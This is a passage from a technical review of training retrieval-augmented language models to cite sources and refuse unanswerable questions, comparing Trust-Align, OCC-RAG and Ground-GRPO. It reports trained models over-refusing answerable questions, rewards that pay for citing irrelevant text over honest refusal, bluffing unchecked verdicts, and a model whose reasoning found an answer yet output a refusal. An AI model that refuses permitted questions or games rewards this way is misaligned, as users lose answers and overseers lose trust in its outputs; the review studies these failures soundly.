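None of these rewards encourages a model to refuse, and the scheme of Huang, Hu and colleagues penalizes refusal. For an ELI5 question with three reference claims and no useful passage, a one-sentence refusal loses 0.6 for the missing claims and 0.2 for having no citation, a total of −0.8. A reply that copies and cites an irrelevant sentence from a passage also loses 0.6 for the claims. But it gains 0.4 for a supported sentence with a good citation, so its total is −0.2 and training favors it over the honest refusal.

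RAG-RL gives a correctly formatted refusal the same answer reward as a wrong answer, which is 0, so a guess without citations scores no lower than a refusal and might earn 5. The model never needs to refuse during training, because the prompt always contains the needed documents. Huang, Madala and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest teaching the model to reply "unanswerable" when the documents are missing. ATTRICITE likewise gives 0 both for selecting a wrong paper and for selecting none, and its dataset keeps only passages whose cited paper the search engine can find. *Towards Transparent RAG* (2025) rewards format, accuracy and the choice of relevant documents, but not refusal. Only GopherCite could decline to answer, using a threshold that its developers applied after training.

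## Training on example answers: Trust-Align and OCC-RAG

A trainer can teach a model to refuse by including refusals in its training data, as examples to copy in SFT or as the better answers in DPO pairs. Song and colleagues did both with Trust-Align, a set of about 19,000 pairs of good and bad answers. OCC-RAG, from June 2026, uses only SFT, with more than three million examples, to train very small models.

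### FRONT, the baseline

The main baseline for Trust-Align is FRONT, which also learns from examples but never learns to refuse. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT write cited answers to questions that people had typed into Google. They discarded uninformative or poorly supported answers and kept nearly 8,000. ChatGPT also extracted the supporting quotes from the cited documents. SFT first trains the model to copy out the quotes before writing the answer. DPO then trains it to prefer ChatGPT's answer to one from a small model.

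Each step raised LLaMA-2-7B's citation F1 score on ELI5, from 4.54 with prompting alone to 41.15 with plain SFT on the cited answers, 46.17 with quoting first, and 56.92 with DPO. ChatGPT, the teacher, scored 48.22. FRONT's quotes were less reliable than GopherCite's because nothing forces the model to copy exactly. Annotators judged 94% of FRONT's quotes genuine on ASQA and 86% on QAMPARI.

When Song and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8b with FRONT, it answered at least 99% of the questions on each of their three main test sets.

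### How Trust-Align builds its examples

Song and colleagues built their pairs in five steps.

1. They took about 10,000 questions from the training portions of ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, rated clusters of questions by how much outside information they needed, and the researchers favored the clusters that needed more.
2. They retrieved 100 passages for each question and picked five that covered as many of the reference answers as the full hundred. They call these the oracle documents.
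3. They recombined relevant and irrelevant documents, so that the same question appears with full support, partial support or none. For the unanswerable versions they chose documents that resemble the supporting ones but entail no reference claim. This gave about 70,000 question-document pairs.
4. They assembled a preferred answer for each pair. GPT-4 received only the reference claims that the documents support, joined them into natural prose and tagged each one. A program then replaced the tags with as few citations as would cover the claims. For unanswerable questions, the preferred answer is a fixed apology.
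5. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7b on the three datasets and had it answer all the pairs. It made at least one error in 40,985 answers, which became candidates for the worse answer in each pair.

The third step matters most for refusal because the question stays the same and only the documents change. If the unanswerable questions in the training data were all different from the answerable ones, a model could learn to refuse certain topics. In the Eiffel Tower example, the right answer would be the opening date when document A is present and the apology when it is missing.

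### Five kinds of error and a severity score

Song and colleagues sorted the faulty answers into five types and gave each type a weight.

| Error | Number of answers | Size of the error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing an answerable question | 8,786 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Answering an unanswerable question | 13,067 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Redundant citations | 12,656 | 1 − citation precision | 0.34 |
| Citations that do not support the statement | 9,592 | 1 − citation recall | 0.26 |
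| Inaccurate or missing claims | 14,783 | 1 − answer correctness | 0.40 |

An answer's severity is calculated by multiplying the size of each of the five errors by its weight and adding the results. The counts add up to more than 40,985 because one answer can have several of the last three errors. The weights for those three are their relative frequencies; for example, 14,783 is 40% of the three counts combined. These weights therefore reflect how often LLaMA-2-7b made each mistake rather than how much the mistake would harm a reader.

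Suppose the question is when work on the Eiffel Tower began and when the tower opened, and documents A, B and C are all present. A reply says that the tower opened on 15 May 1889, citing A and C, and that work began in 1884, citing B. It contains one of the two supported claims, so its answer correctness is 1/2. One of its two sentences has the support of its citations, so citation recall is also 1/2. Only the citation of A is good, because C adds nothing and B contradicts the sentence it accompanies, so citation precision is 1/3. The severity is

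0.34 × 2/3 + 0.26 × 1/2 + 0.40 × 1/2 = 0.56

A refusal of the same question would score 0.50, so this half-right answer ranks as slightly worse than no answer.

Song and colleagues kept the more severe half of the faulty answers for both answerable and unanswerable questions, which left about 19,000 pairs for DPO. The ranking does little to separate faulty answers to unanswerable questions. The published counts add up only if the researchers did not also count citation and claim errors in those answers, which would then all score exactly 0.50.

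A stricter selection might have worked better. When Song and colleagues kept only the worst quarter of the errors, LLaMA-3-8b's Trust-Score rose from 54.95 to 57.73 on QAMPARI and from 44.87 to 47.55 on ELI5, and barely changed on ASQA. They suggest that the milder errors add mostly redundant examples.

### Results, and how much of them is refusal

Song and colleagues trained nine open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and tested each on three datasets. Trust-Align beat the baselines on Trust-Score in 26 of the 27 configurations. The exception was Qwen-2.5-7b on ELI5, where FRONT scored 46.34 and Trust-Align 45.04. The table gives Trust-Scores for LLaMA-3-8b, including a version they trained only by SFT on the preferred answers.

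| Dataset | FRONT | Trust-Align, SFT only | Trust-Align, DPO | Gain of DPO over FRONT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 56.67 | 66.45 | 69.23 | 12.56 |
| QAMPARI | 18.91 | 50.99 | 54.95 | 36.04 |
| ELI5 | 27.18 | 44.83 | 44.87 | 17.69 |

Much of Trust-Align's advantage over FRONT comes from refusal. When Song and colleagues removed all unanswerable questions from the training data, LLaMA-3-8b answered every ASQA question and its Trust-Score fell to 59.03, only 2.4 points above FRONT. With those questions included, its grounded refusal score was 63 to 71 on the three datasets. Deciding by coin toss whether to refuse would score 45 to 49, so the model had learned something about which questions to refuse.

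The trained model also refused many questions that it should have answered. The DPO version of LLaMA-3-8b answered 68% of the answerable questions on ASQA, 50% on QAMPARI and 35% on ELI5. GPT-4, with a prompt that told it to refuse when necessary, answered 96%, 99% and 89%. But GPT-4 refused only 29% to 46% of the unanswerable questions, while the trained model refused 65% to 90%. The answer ratio understates the trained model's over-refusal because it also counts answers to unanswerable questions. On ELI5, 207 questions were answerable and the trained model answered 155, but only 73 of those 155 were answerable. *GRACE* (2026) also reported over-refusal by Trust-Align in a later test.

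The training labels may contribute to this, because TRUE helped produce them and misses many sufficient documents. TRUE also helped label the test questions, which favors a model that has learned TRUE's labeling patterns. When Song and colleagues relabeled QAMPARI by string search alone, the same model's grounded refusal score dropped from 70.73 to 56.84.

The training carried over to ExpertQA, where LLaMA-3-8b scored 54.85, about the same as GPT-4 (54.69) and well above FRONT (37.32). However, the LLaMA model answered only 38% of the answerable questions. Larger models can benefit too. SFT on the Trust-Align answers raised GPT-4o's Trust-Score on all three main datasets, most on QAMPARI, where it rose from 33.69 to 56.99.

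### Did the answers become more correct?

Answer correctness improved for all nine models on QAMPARI, but for only five on ELI5 and two on ASQA. Song and colleagues attribute the mixed results to the measure, because a model that answers every question can raise its score with remembered facts. Measured by ordinary recall, LLaMA-3-8b scored 18 points lower on ASQA with Trust-Align than with FRONT. On their own measure, which ignores claims that the documents do not support, the gap was 8 points.

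The measure's penalty for over-refusal explains only part of the remaining difference. Dividing the published recall by the share of answerable questions that the model answered gives its average score on those questions. For LLaMA-3-8b on ASQA, this is 74% of the supported claims with Trust-Align and 79% with FRONT. Memory could still explain the difference, because a remembered claim counts whenever the documents also contain it.

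Other evidence suggests that the training did reduce reliance on memory. Song and colleagues checked whether the wrong items in QAMPARI answers appeared anywhere in the documents. The share that did not was 27.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.7% for GPT-4 and 4.4% for LLaMA-3-8b after Trust-Align. The trained model's remaining mistakes mostly involved picking the wrong item from the documents.

### What SFT and DPO each contributed

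Most of the improvement came from SFT. On LLaMA-3-8b, it accounts for 9.8 of the 12.6 points gained over FRONT on ASQA, 32.1 of 36.0 on QAMPARI and almost all of the 17.7 on ELI5. DPO scored higher than SFT in 26 of the 27 configurations, but usually by only a few points.

DPO mainly improved citations. LLaMA-3-8b's grounded citation score rose from 80.95 to 88.26 on ASQA and from 48.01 to 58.77 on QAMPARI, while its grounded refusal score fell slightly on all three datasets. A DPO pair can mark an extra citation as a mistake, which an SFT example cannot. SFT can teach refusal without a rejected answer for comparison, because a refusal is a single fixed sentence.

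DPO also worsened this model's over-refusal. The share of answerable questions the model answered fell from 80% to 68% on ASQA and from 49% to 35% on ELI5. For LLaMA-3.2-3b, that share rose from 79% to 89% on ASQA, so DPO does not always worsen over-refusal.

Some of DPO's advantage could come from training on more questions. Sim and colleagues, who later used the Trust-Align data as a baseline for reinforcement learning, put the SFT set at about 10,000 examples and the DPO set at about 17,000.

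### OCC-RAG: three million worked examples

Trust-Align trains a model on finished answers. In *OCC-RAG*, Savkin, Goncharov and colleagues (2026) also include the reasoning that leads to the answers. They trained two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, on about 3.25 million synthetic examples. Each example has a question, Wikipedia passages that include distractors, a reasoning trace and a final answer.

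Most of the corpus, 2.78 million examples, consists of questions that a single passage answers. Given a paragraph, gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, generated ten short questions with answers. A program then collected distractor paragraphs from linked Wikipedia pages, keeping the 20 most similar in wording to the original. Another model filtered out bad questions.

Questions that combine several facts are harder to generate, because the model that writes the question may get its own answer wrong. Savkin and colleagues therefore chose the answer before generating the question. They converted passages from the training portion of Musique into a graph of facts, sampled a path through the graph, and asked gpt-oss-120B to write a question that required following that path. One path goes from the character Karen Hayes to the television series *24*, then to its main character, Jack Bauer,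 and then to the Counter Terrorist Unit. The resulting question is which unit the main character of the series featuring Karen Hayes belongs to. The corpus contains 427,000 multi-fact questions, and training used each one three times.

The last 43,000 examples are refusals, about 1.3% of the corpus but more than twice the number of pairs in Trust-Align. To create them, Savkin and colleagues removed some of the supporting text and gave the rest to a small reading-comprehension model. If its answer no longer matched the original, they labeled the question unanswerable. The remaining text is still relevant, so the model being trained cannot simply learn to refuse when the passages are off topic. However, some questions might be labeled unanswerable only because the small model failed to find an answer that was still in the text.

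A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, then wrote the reasoning traces. Each trace states what the question asks, goes through what each source contributes, combines the relevant facts, declares the question answerable or unanswerable, and gives the answer. The declaration makes the model decide separately whether to refuse before it answers. Savkin and colleagues dropped traces with missing sections, wrong answers or excessive length. They also dropped those that answered a question labeled unanswerable, which should catch some of the bad labels. Accurate quotation of sources is one of the stated aims, but none of these checks tests for it, and the published evaluation has no citation score.

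The table compares the results with those of ordinary Qwen3 models in reasoning mode. HotpotQA and Musique scores are the percentage of replies that contain the reference answer. ConFiQA gives the model documents that contradict well-known facts and counts the answers that follow the documents. The last column is the percentage of unanswerable Musique questions that the model refused to answer.

| Model | HotpotQA | Musique | ConFiQA | Unanswerable Musique |
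|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.8 | 17.2 | 64.5 | 70.0 |
| OCC-RAG-0.6B | 57.6 | 36.6 | 79.9 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9 | 30.7 | 70.4 | 82.8 |
| OCC-RAG-1.7B | 60.9 | 38.2 | 81.4 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.1 | 41.5 | 74.1 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 43.9 | 77.6 | 90.3 |

The smaller model improved on every benchmark. The larger one tied with Qwen3-1.7B on HotpotQA, and its gain on Musique may come partly from training questions built from the same dataset. The clearest result is on ConFiQA, which tests passages that conflict with known facts. Both OCC-RAG models beat every other model in the comparison there, including some with 32 billion parameters. In an example of such a conflict, a passage claims that Charles de Gaulle became the first US president in 2022. OCC-RAG-1.7B answers de Gaulle, which is right by the strict standard of grounding, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama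 model answers George Washington.

The refusal scores cover only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused everything would score 100. The two OCC-RAG models gave the reference answer to under 40% of the answerable Musique questions, and Savkin and colleagues do not report how many of the rest the models refused and how many they got wrong.

They also tried training on the easy questions first and adding the harder ones later. This made no measurable difference, which agrees with RAG-RL's finding that the order of examples hardly matters.

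### What examples add and what they cost

Examples help most when a model almost never produces the right behaviour, since GRPO then has little to reinforce. One pass over the Trust-Align answers shows the model thousands of refusals. Examples also carry more information than a reward, which is only one number per reply, or a few at best. An OCC-RAG trace supplies a target for every word, and it shows the model which passage to ignore and when to declare the question unanswerable.

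However, small models do not always need a teacher. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-0.8B with GRPO and a search tool, without distillation during training. The trained model clearly outperformed the original on seven benchmarks. Its task was to search and answer, which a pretrained model already attempts.

Most of the work in OCC-RAG is making the data. Training the smaller model took 17 hours on eight H100 graphics processors, but first a 120-billion-parameter model had to write the questions and a 27-billion-parameter model had to write the traces. Trust-Align needed far less from its teacher model, GPT-4, which received the facts and only had to put them into prose. The method therefore depends more on reference claims than on GPT-4's knowledge. A reward based on exact match also needs reference answers, but no person or model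 has to write out the full reply.

A model trained on example answers can also learn their faults. GPT-4 scored 2.45 points higher than the best Trust-Align model on ELI5, and Song and colleagues suspect that the training answers lacked detail. For example, the original human answer to a question about why burns blister explained that blisters protect the skin beneath from further damage and infection. The automatic breakdown of that answer into reference claims omitted this point, so a training answer assembled from the claims would omit it too. A model trained on such answers would learn to extract less information than the documents contain.

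The bad answers in Trust-Align have a similar limitation. They are the mistakes of one fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7b, but Song and colleagues also used them to train Qwen and Phi models, which may make different mistakes. The pairs also stay the same as the model improves, so DPO keeps penalizing errors the model may no longer make and cannot correct new ones, such as refusing more often. Reinforcement learning scores the model's current answers, so it can penalize those refusals as they appear if the reward counts them as errors.

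## Ground-GRPO: answers and citations first, refusal second

None of the citation rewards described so far encouraged a model to refuse, and Trust-Align taught refusal only by example. In June 2025, Sim and colleagues introduced Ground-GRPO, which rewards refusal directly, along with answers and citations. The model first learns to answer and cite on questions it can answer from its documents. It then trains on a larger set that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions.

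### The rewards in each stage

For Stage 1, Sim and colleagues took 100 answerable questions from each of ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5, using the examples that Trust-Align had prepared for supervised training. The model must write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its final answer between another. A reply can earn four rewards:

- Tag count: a quarter of a point for each of the four tags that appears exactly once, so at most 1.
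- Format: 1 point if the whole reply has the required format.
- Exact match: 0.5 for a statement that contains a reference answer.
- Citation: for a statement that contains a reference answer, +0.5 if its citation is correct and −0.5 if it is not. An entailment model makes this check. Other statements earn 0.

A reply in the wrong format keeps its tag points and earns nothing else, however good its answer.

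Stage 2 uses 1,000 questions from each dataset, half of them answerable. It keeps the rewards of Stage 1 and adds one for refusal. A reply counts as a refusal if its similarity to the set apology exceeds 0.85. On an unanswerable question, a refusal receives its similarity score, which is 1 for an exact copy of the apology, and any other reply receives 0. On an answerable question, a refusal receives 0 and any other reply receives 0.5.

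GRPO samples eight replies to each question and goes through the training set four times.

### Scoring a reply step by step

The scoring program first adds the tag points. If the format is wrong, it stops. Otherwise it adds the format point and looks up whether the question is answerable. If the question is answerable and the reply is not a refusal, the program adds 0.5 for attempting an answer and then the exact-match and citation points. If the question is unanswerable, the program adds only the refusal reward and does not check whether the reply contains a reference answer.

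The table applies these rules to the question of when the Eiffel Tower opened. Document A gives the date, document B describes the foundations and document C describes the painting. Every reply has the right format, so it starts with 2 points.

| Documents | Reply | Refusal reward | Exact match | Citation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 15 May 1889, citing A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
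| A, B and C | 15 May 1889, citing C | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| A, B and C | January 1887, citing B | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| A, B and C | The set apology | 0 | none | none | 2.0 |
| B and C | The set apology | 1 | none | none | 3.0 |
| B and C | 15 May 1889, citing B | 0 | none | none | 2.0 |

The right answer with the wrong citation again scores the same as the wrong answer, here because the citation penalty cancels the half point for the exact match. On an answerable question, any attempt, even a wrong one, scores higher than the apology. A refusal in the model's own words counts as an attempt, so it earns 2.5 on an answerable question, half a point more than the apology, but only the format points on an unanswerable one.

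### When answering pays

As with the simpler reward considered earlier, the model should answer only if s, the chance that the documents contain the answer, is high enough. Let v be the points that an answer to an answerable question earns beyond those for format. A correct refusal earns 1, so answering pays when

s > 1 / (1 + v)

Sim and colleagues do not calculate this break-even probability, but it follows from their rewards. For a reply with a single statement it comes to:

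| Answer given if the question is answerable | v | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Right and well cited | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.40 |
| Right but miscited | 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Right but miscited, with no citation penalty | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.50 |

A model should answer when the probability that the documents contain the answer exceeds 1/(1.5 + g), where g is the chance that its answer is both right and well cited. Citation quality affects the threshold because a miscited answer gets no more reward than a wrong one. A model that cites well should therefore answer even when the documents are slightly more likely than not to lack the answer, while one that cites badly should refuse unless it is fairly sure that they contain it.

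The threshold for longer replies is uncertain, because Sim and colleagues define the exact-match and citation rewards for one statement and don't explain how to combine the rewards for several. They say the exact-match score is based on the number of correct hits, which suggests that the rewards are added together. In that case, three right, well-cited statements would give v = 3.5 and a threshold of 22%, and the reward would favor answering many list questions whose documents probably don't contain the answer.

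The thresholds also assume that GRPO only subtracts the group's mean. If it also divides by the standard deviation, the size of the difference between rewards can stop affecting the advantages. Suppose four of eight replies to an answerable question are refusals that earn 2.0 and the other four are well-cited answers that earn 3.5. The answers get an advantage of +1 and the refusals −1. If the answers are all miscited and earn 2.5, the advantages are the same. An unanswerable question with the same split gives +1 to the refusals and −1 to the answers. The two kinds of question then have equal and opposite effects, so the break-even probability is one half in all three rows of the table.

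Sim and colleagues used the software library TRL, which divides by the standard deviation by default, according to Mintlify's documentation page *grpo trainer*. They do not say whether they kept the default. In *Abstention as an Action*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for rewards that penalize wrong answers and give 0 for abstaining. Once answers are so rare that a group contains at most one, this division moves the learned threshold to one half, whatever penalty the designer chose.

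A trained model may not follow its threshold closely. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes training runs in which the reward was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and from −1 to 0 for abstaining. With −1 for abstaining, the models answered nearly everything. With −0.9, they answered far fewer questions, even though the break-even probability was only 5%. Raising the reward from −0.9 to 0, which raised the break-even probability to 50%, did not steadily reduce the number of answers further.

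### Two stages against one

Sim and colleagues compared training with Stage 1 alone, Stage 2 alone, and both in sequence. Stage 2 alone is the combined objective, since it applies every reward from the first update. They used three reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer: Qwen-3-4b and Qwen-3-8b in reasoning mode, and a version of LLaMA-3.1-8b trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

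On ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5, the two-stage version beat Stage 2 alone in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset. Its Trust-Score averaged 6.8% higher than that of Stage 2 alone and 12.5% higher than that of Stage 1 alone. Grounded refusal improved most, by 15.8%.

On ExpertQA, which was not in the training data, training with both stages gave the best result for all three models. The last two columns of the table follow from the published answer ratios and grounded refusal scores. For comparison, 31% of the ExpertQA questions are answerable.

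| Model | Training | Trust-Score | Answer ratio | Answerable questions answered | Unanswerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4b | None | 40.74 | 82.5% | 91% | 21% |
| | Stage 2 only | 43.24 | 85.1% | 95% | 20% |
| | Both stages | 46.35 | 68.5% | 84% | 39% |
| Qwen-3-8b | None | 42.23 | 82.6% | 94% | 22% |
| | Stage 2 only | 44.46 | 80.8% | 93% | 25% |
| | Both stages | 52.55 | 52.7% | 73% | 57% |
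| LLaMA-3.1-8b | None | 27.70 | 98.0% | 99% | 3% |
| | Stage 2 only | 30.59 | 97.7% | 99% | 3% |
| | Both stages | 47.06 | 45.5% | 68% | 65% |

Training with the combined objective produced almost no refusal that carried over to these questions. The LLaMA model refused 3% of the unanswerable ones both before and after training, even though half of its 3,000 training questions had been unanswerable. With both stages, it refused 65% of the unanswerable questions but also about a third of the answerable ones, so staging improved the score partly through over-refusal. The refusals were still far from random, because the model refused unanswerable questions about twice as often as answerable ones.

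Refusal also accounts for most of the gain in Trust-Score. It contributed 12.3 of the 16.5 points that the LLaMA model gained over Stage 2 alone, and 5.1 of the 8.1 that Qwen-3-8b gained. Qwen-3-4b gained 3.1 points, all from refusal, while its answers became slightly less correct. Its grounded refusal score of 52.86 is only a little above the 48.2 expected from deciding by coin toss whether to refuse.

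Stage 1 cannot have taught the models to refuse, because after stage 1 alone the three models answered 94% to 99% of the ExpertQA questions. Both Qwen models also scored lower than they had without training. Stage 1 somehow prepares models to learn refusal even though it makes them refuse less.

The result is even more surprising because GRPO can reinforce a refusal only if the model samples one. Qwen-3-4b refused about 21% of the unanswerable questions before training and 7.5% after Stage 1. If its refusals were spread evenly across questions, the share of eight-reply groups with at least one refusal would fall from about 86% to 46%. By this measure, Stage 1 should have made refusal harder to learn.

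Two later systems also train in stages. *TRIO* (2026) compared a two-stage reward for RAG with using the second stage's reward throughout, both on Llama-3.1-8B. The single-reward version did 5.9% worse on two datasets similar to the training data and 17.03% worse on two unfamiliar ones. But it earned higher rewards during training, so the problem seems to have been overfitting rather than a reward too noisy to learn from.

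*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also teaches answering first and abstention second, but for the opposite reason. Its models answer from memory, and with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, they soon abstained on nearly everything. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining always has the advantage in them. KARL's first stage therefore gives wrong answers and abstentions the same reward on part of the data. Ground-GRPO avoids this problem on answerable questions because a wrong answer earns half a point more than a refusal.

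### Why the first stage might help

Sim and colleagues argue that a joint reward for answering, citing and refusing is too noisy to teach all three at once. The best support comes from *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chipmaker NVIDIA. When GRPO compares two replies on two rewards that are each 0 or 1, and one reply earns neither, it gives the other reply the same advantage whether that reply earned one reward or both. Liu and colleagues instead normalized each reward separately before adding them. Over five runs that trained a small model to call software tools, this gave better scores for both correctness and format than ordinary GRPO. They also found that when one reward is much easier to earn than the others, a model often concentrates on it, even if the trainer gives the harder rewards more weight.

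That explanation fits Ground-GRPO less well than it first appears to. The two-stage version uses the same joint reward in Stage 2, on the same 3,000 questions. On unanswerable questions, refusing and citing never compete for credit, because only format and refusal are rewarded. On answerable questions, the reward does lose information by scoring a wrong answer and a miscited one equally, but Stage 1 does the same, giving each 2.0 points. Any harmful noise would therefore have to come from updates on some questions disturbing what the model does on others.

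Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied that kind of disturbance. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a program is correct. If it calls the program buggy, it must supply an input on which the program fails, but it gets paid for the verdict "correct" without any check. Updates on correct programs push the model toward saying "correct", and this carries over to buggy programs. The effect fades once the model gives nearly the same verdict on every correct program, because groups without disagreement produce no push. After ten steps at one reward setting, a code model recognized 26% of buggy programs if the training set included correct ones and 92% if it did not. (The model trained only on buggy programs paid for this later, and by step 30 it called every correct program buggy.)

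In Ground-GRPO, answering would correspond to the verdict "correct". Training on answerable questions teaches the model to answer, and the habit spreads to unanswerable ones. This spread might be over by the end of stage 1, before the refusal reward is introduced. Bottman and Oblomkov's staged schedule worked this way on a logic task. They first trained a model under a reward given only for answers with valid proofs, then switched to a harsher reward. In three runs, the model kept giving the honest verdict on at least 67% of the test cases where bluffing would be rewarded. Models trained under the harsher reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% and recovered to at most 47%.

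The ExpertQA figures allow a rough test of this explanation. In Bottman and Oblomkov's formula, how strongly a question pushes the model depends on h(1 − h), where h in this case is the chance of a refusal. If questions of each kind are alike, the ratio of the push from answerable questions to that from unanswerable ones fell from 0.48 to 0.27 during Stage 1 for Qwen-3-4b, as the explanation predicts. For the LLaMA model, which gained the most from staging, the ratio fell only from 0.34 to 0.29, so the explanation does not account for the largest effect, at least on these questions.

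A simpler possibility is that Stage 1 teaches the format. A badly formatted reply earns at most 1 point and a well-formatted one at least 2. Until the model has mastered the format, a proper refusal with a missing tag scores lower than an unsupported answer with all its tags. Other researchers have met this problem. *UR²* (2025) spends a first stage of only ten steps on format and search-tool use before rewarding good answers. *WinDOM* (2026), which trains models to find items on a computer screen, found that GRPO failed on a small model without a warm start because format errors dominated the early reward. In RAG-RL, the format reward alone produced more than half of the total gain on Musique.

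But the combined run did learn something beyond the format. It raised the LLaMA model's grounded citation score on ExpertQA from 23.48 to 32.96, and badly formatted replies earn nothing for citations. It also had ten times as many questions as Stage 1 to learn the format from. Sim and colleagues do not report how often replies had the right format. They could have tested this explanation with a first stage that rewarded only format.

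Extra training is less likely to explain the gain, because Stage 1 adds only 300 questions to 3,000. In a separate experiment, Sim and colleagues trained Stage 2 on 300, 1,000 and 3,000 questions, and the tenfold increase raised Trust-Score only moderately. Grounded refusal improved most consistently, and the answer ratio fell on all three datasets as the training set grew. Answer correctness on QAMPARI rose from 25.96 to 37.84 between 300 and 1,000 questions and then leveled off. On ELI5 it rose gradually from 22.40 to 28.38, and on ASQA it stayed at about 52. Citation scores improved on ASQA and QAMPARI but barely changed on ELI5. The extra 300 questions should therefore make little difference, unless answerable questions are especially useful at the start of training.

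The falling answer ratio suggests that models learn refusal late, and that a longer combined run might catch up. Bottman and Oblomkov's account would predict this if the early push toward answering eventually fades. Sim and colleagues did not test this or compare the two-stage version with a combined run on 3,300 questions.

Chance is harder to rule out. Sim and colleagues report no repeated runs, and the nine comparisons come from only three models tested on three datasets each. If staging made no difference, all three models would score higher with it on ExpertQA one time in eight. Repeated runs of similar training usually differ by about a point. *QLPO* (2026) gives standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.7 points for GRPO over three seeds, and *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) gives 0.8 to 1.0 for three nearly identical runs of a related method. The best and worst of three seeds for the best GRPO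 model in *WinDOM* differed by 0.4 to 0.9 points. Gains of 8 and 16 points are much larger than these differences.

However, those figures measure success on tasks, and refusal may vary much more. Two of Bottman and Oblomkov's runs, with the same reward just below the break-even point, looked alike for 30 steps, and then only one recovered. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) likewise found that one small model's refusal pattern changed with the random seed, though that model was trained by distillation. The LLaMA model's shift from answering 98% of questions to answering 45% could reflect the same kind of variation between runs. Staging probably helped in these experiments, since the improvement appeared in all three models and was large in two. But the size of the benefit is uncertain, and none of the explanations has been tested directly.

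### Removing the citation penalty

Sim and colleagues also trained Qwen-3-4b and Qwen-3-8b without the half-point penalty for a bad citation. The answer ratio ended up near 100% for both models on all three datasets. Qwen-3-8b's grounded refusal score on QAMPARI fell from 67.96 to 22.78, exactly the score of a model that never refuses. (The paper's main text gives these two numbers as citation scores, but its figure caption correctly gives them as refusal scores.)

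The break-even calculation suggests why a rule about citations decides whether a model refuses. Suppose a model answers 70% of answerable questions correctly and cites well in 60% of those correct answers. With the citation penalty, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing once the chance that the question is answerable exceeds 52%. Without the penalty, the threshold is 49%. Half of the training questions are answerable, so a model that cannot yet tell which ones are should refuse with the penalty and answer without it. Once it answers everything, it produces no more refusals for GRPO to reinforce.

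Dividing by the standard deviation does not remove this effect when the answers in a group differ. For example, eight replies to an answerable question might include two well-cited right answers, two miscited ones and four refusals. With the penalty, the miscited answers have an advantage of 0 and the refusals −0.82. Without it, the miscited answers have +0.58 and the refusals −0.96, so the update rewards miscited answers and discourages refusing more strongly.

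Removing the penalty slightly improved Qwen-3-4b's answer correctness and Trust-Score and hardly changed its grounded refusal. Sim and colleagues conclude that the penalty is a mild regularizer for smaller models and a crucial constraint for larger ones. But the scores match those of the instruction-tuned versions, which answer without a reasoning stage. The instruction-tuned Qwen-3-4b already answered 98% to 100% of the questions with the penalty in place, so it had almost no refusals to lose. The experiment therefore gives little information about the effect of model size, and the dramatic result comes from Qwen-3-8b alone.

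### Reasoning that contradicts the answer

The rewards check only the final answer, and Sim and colleagues noticed that it sometimes disagreed with the model's reasoning. When asked who has the most goals in world football, one model compared the candidates in its reasoning and settled on Josef Bican with 805 goals, naming two sources for the count. It then refused to answer, giving the fixed apology as its final response.

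This reply earns the same reward as a refusal by a model that found nothing. If the label is "answerable", both earn 2 points. If the label is "unanswerable", perhaps because the entailment model missed the supporting passage, both earn 3, and training reinforces the contradiction.

To discourage such replies, Sim and colleagues added a reward equal to an entailment model's score for how well the reasoning supports the decision to answer or refuse. They tested it with Qwen-3-4b and LLaMA-3.1-8b, each on three datasets. Agreement between reasoning and answer rose by 8% on average, while Trust-Score fell in five of the six cases, by an average of 1.2%. The results for refusal were mixed. The LLaMA model's grounded refusal score rose from 61.63 to 68.44 on QAMPARI but fell on the other two datasets.

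An average loss of 1.2% is close to the usual difference between repeated runs, so the reward may not have caused any real loss. The gain in agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because an entailment model supplied both the reward and the measurement. A model can earn the reward in two ways. In the Bican case, it could give the answer it had found, or it could keep the apology and write reasoning that contains no answer. Only the separate rewards for answers and refusals favor giving the answer.

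In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) had better results with search agents, models that issue their own search queries over several turns before they answer. They rewarded reasoning that made proper use of the retrieved text. Their agent's answers followed from its reasoning about 7.7% more often than those of a similar agent rewarded only for right answers, and it was also more accurate. They used PPO and scored individual turns, whereas GRPO in Ground-GRPO gives the reasoning and the final answer the same advantage.

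## The starting model and the order of training

The stage comparisons used reasoning models. Sim and colleagues also applied Ground-GRPO to the instruction-tuned versions, which answer without reasoning first. The two Qwen-3 versions are one model with its reasoning mode on or off, while the two LLaMA-3.1-8B versions are separate models. Sim and colleagues then combined Ground-GRPO with SFT and DPO on the Trust-Align answers, in both orders.

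### Reasoning and instruction-tuned models

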